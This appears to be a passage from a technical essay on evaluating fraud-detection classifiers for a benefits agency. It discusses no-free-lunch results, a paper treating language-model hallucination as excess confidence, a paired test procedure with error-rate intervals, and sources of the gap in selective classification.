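Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, gives a formal version for comparing two learning methods. Let *V* be a list of the probabilities that each kind of case is positive, and let *A*₀(*V*) and *A*₁(*V*) be the two methods' average accuracies on kinds of cases missing from the training data. If the training set is too small to include every kind of case that can occur, then

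∫ (*A*₀(*V*) − *A*₁(*V*)) *dV* = 0

The integral gives equal weight to every possible list *V*. This is a properly stated conservation principle, with a fixed quantity (average accuracy over all conceivable problems), a permitted change (any replacement of the learning method) and an assumption (that all problems count equally).

The agency, however, faces only one of these problems. An improvement in its fraud detection may be offset only by worse performance on an imaginary population of claimants where fraud follows different patterns. The law also applies only to comparisons between learning methods, so it does not cover what happens when the agency moves a threshold, adds a reviewer or requests a bank record.

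The equal weighting is also hard to defend. It makes past cases useless as a guide to new kinds of cases, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If there are many kinds of cases, it also implies that about half of new ones will almost certainly be positive, but only 10% of the agency's claims are fraudulent.

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's proof but argued that it matters only in a uniformly random universe. When some problems are more likely than others, expected performance stays fixed only under special symmetries. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and argues that real problems share much structure, which neural networks are well suited to learn.

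The law does support the more modest conclusion that no method that learns from data alone can be the best for every problem, so each one needs some built-in preference for certain patterns. This gives an agency a reason to test a vendor's system on the agency's own claims, even if the system worked well elsewhere.

### Information conservation and hallucination

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), conservation is something a language model may have to give up. The paper treats the model as a collection of parts with partial knowledge, which compete to influence the answer like bidders in an auction. Ideally, four things would be true:

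- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer contains no more confidence than the parts supplied, which Karpowicz calls information conservation.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can achieve all four. The conflict disappears if the parts do not compete.

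Two other versions of the theorem use different accounting rules. One covers parts that give probabilities, and its accounts don't balance whenever the parts give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. For example, suppose two parts give that word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model averages them to 0.7. Under log loss, the parts' average penalty is 0.40, but the model's penalty is only 0.36.

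Karpowicz defines hallucination as this kind of excess confidence and says that the theorem does not prove that an answer must be false. The theorem therefore does not set a minimum rate of wrong answers or show that a model with fewer wrong answers must refuse more questions.

The third version concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. The size of the excess in this version depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts. The choice of division does not affect the model's output, so the excess cannot be a count of wrong answers.

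Extra confidence can also be justified. Suppose half of a group of claims are fraudulent, and either of two documents alone would raise the probability of fraud for a particular claim to 80%. If the documents are independent evidence, the correct probability given both is 94%.

Karpowicz suggests checking whether an answer stays within what an outside body of evidence supports. This is useful but does not replace checking whether the answer is true, because the evidence can be wrong or can fail to support a true answer. An evaluator should therefore count unsupported answers and wrong answers separately.

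### A test procedure

To find out whether a change removes errors or only moves them, the agency can take these steps:

1. Fix the population and the labels. Run the old and new systems on the same claims, and have auditors determine the true labels without knowing what either system decided.
2. Draw whole curves. Plot false positives and false negatives separately at every abstention rate.
3. Match the abstention rate and the human cost. Compare the pipelines at the same number of reviews and the same reviewer time, and include the cost of any new documents.
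4. Count every outcome, including reviewers' errors, undecided claims, needless abstentions and the results for each group of people.
5. Report the uncertainty in the difference between the two pipelines.
6. Decide whether the system moved along its old curve or the curve itself moved.

The agency can assign claims at random to the old or new pipeline and give each pipeline its own reviewers. Running both pipelines on the same claims does not work for reviewers, because they may remember a claim they have already seen. Their accuracy may also depend on the other claims in their queue.

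The bank record shows why the agency needs whole curves. The table gives the fewest errors the system can make at each abstention rate, before any reviewer decides the remaining claims:

| Abstention rate | Errors without the record | Errors with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 680 | 580 |
| 5% | 480 | 430 |
| 9% | 360 | 335 |
| 18% | 180 | 180 |

A test at 18% would show no benefit from the record, because at that rate the system abstains on all of group D either way. A single summary figure can also fail to show the improvement. For example, the total variation distance between frauds and honest claims is 0.711 with or without the record.

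Suppose two vendors offer to improve a system that abstains on 9% of claims and has a selective error rate of 4.0%. One reduces the rate to 2.2% by making the system abstain on group C as well. The other reduces it to 3.7% by using the bank record, without adding abstentions. Only the second vendor has moved the curve, because the agency could get the first vendor's larger reduction by changing its own threshold.

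Testing both systems on the same claims also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 2,000 audited claims, the old system makes 100 errors and the new one 80. They disagree on 60 claims, and the new system is right on 40 of these. Its error rate is 1.0 percentage point lower, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 points. With a separate sample of 2,000 claims for each system, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.3 points, so the agency could not be confident of any improvement.

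To show that errors stayed the same, researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that counts as no change, such as half a percentage point in either direction, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. If the two systems disagree on 3% of claims, this takes at least 4,600 audited claims. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small study will often produce one even if the error rate has changed.

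### What can move the curve

To find out how much room for improvement remains, the agency can compare its system with an ideal one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use an ideal system that gives the same answers but always abstains on the wrong ones first. If *a* is the accuracy at full coverage and *c* is the coverage, the ideal selective accuracy is

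1 if *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*

The agency's system is right on 93.2% of claims. At 91% coverage, the ideal system would make no errors, while the real one is right on 96.0% of the claims it decides, a gap of 4.0 percentage points.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to five sources. The examples in the table are for the benefits agency:

| Source of the gap | Example | Possible remedy |
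|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | frauds that look just like honest claims | new information, such as the bank record, or cleaner labels |
| A classifier that is too simple | a pattern in the claims that the system cannot learn | a more flexible model |
| Poor ranking | confident wrong answers and doubtful right ones | several models combined, or a better measure of confidence |
| Small samples | too few audited claims to set the threshold well | more labelled claims |
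| Imperfect training or changed cases | a new type of fraud | better training, or training adapted to the new cases |

The five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, which can be larger than the gap itself, so the breakdown is better for listing possible sources of the gap than for dividing the gap among them. If the agency's scores already use everything in the claims, ambiguity is the only source left. At 91% coverage, the ambiguity term and the gap are both 4.0 points, but at 95% coverage, the term is 5.1 points and the gap is only 3.2. The sources also overlap, since a more flexible model often improves both the answers and their ranking.

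The paper's formula for the second source needs a correction. It subtracts the probability that the case is positive from the probability that the system's answer is right. For group A, these are 0.01 and 0.99, so the formula gives an error of 0.98, even though clearing those claims is the best possible decision. The term should measure how much more often the system is wrong than the best possible classifier would be on the same cases.

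Rabanser and Papernot tested three neural networks on photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate confidence, made the confidence scores better match how often the networks were right but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which cases the system abstained on first. The gap grew when the researchers digitally corrupted the photographs and when they tested a cancer-detection model on images from a different hospital.

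They also suggest testing the ranking directly by training a second model to predict, for each claim, whether the system's answer will be wrong. If this model identifies errors better than the system's own confidence does, the agency can use it to choose which claims to set aside, and the curve will improve without any change to the system's answers. If several such models do no better, the agency will probably gain more from a better classifier or new information about the claims.
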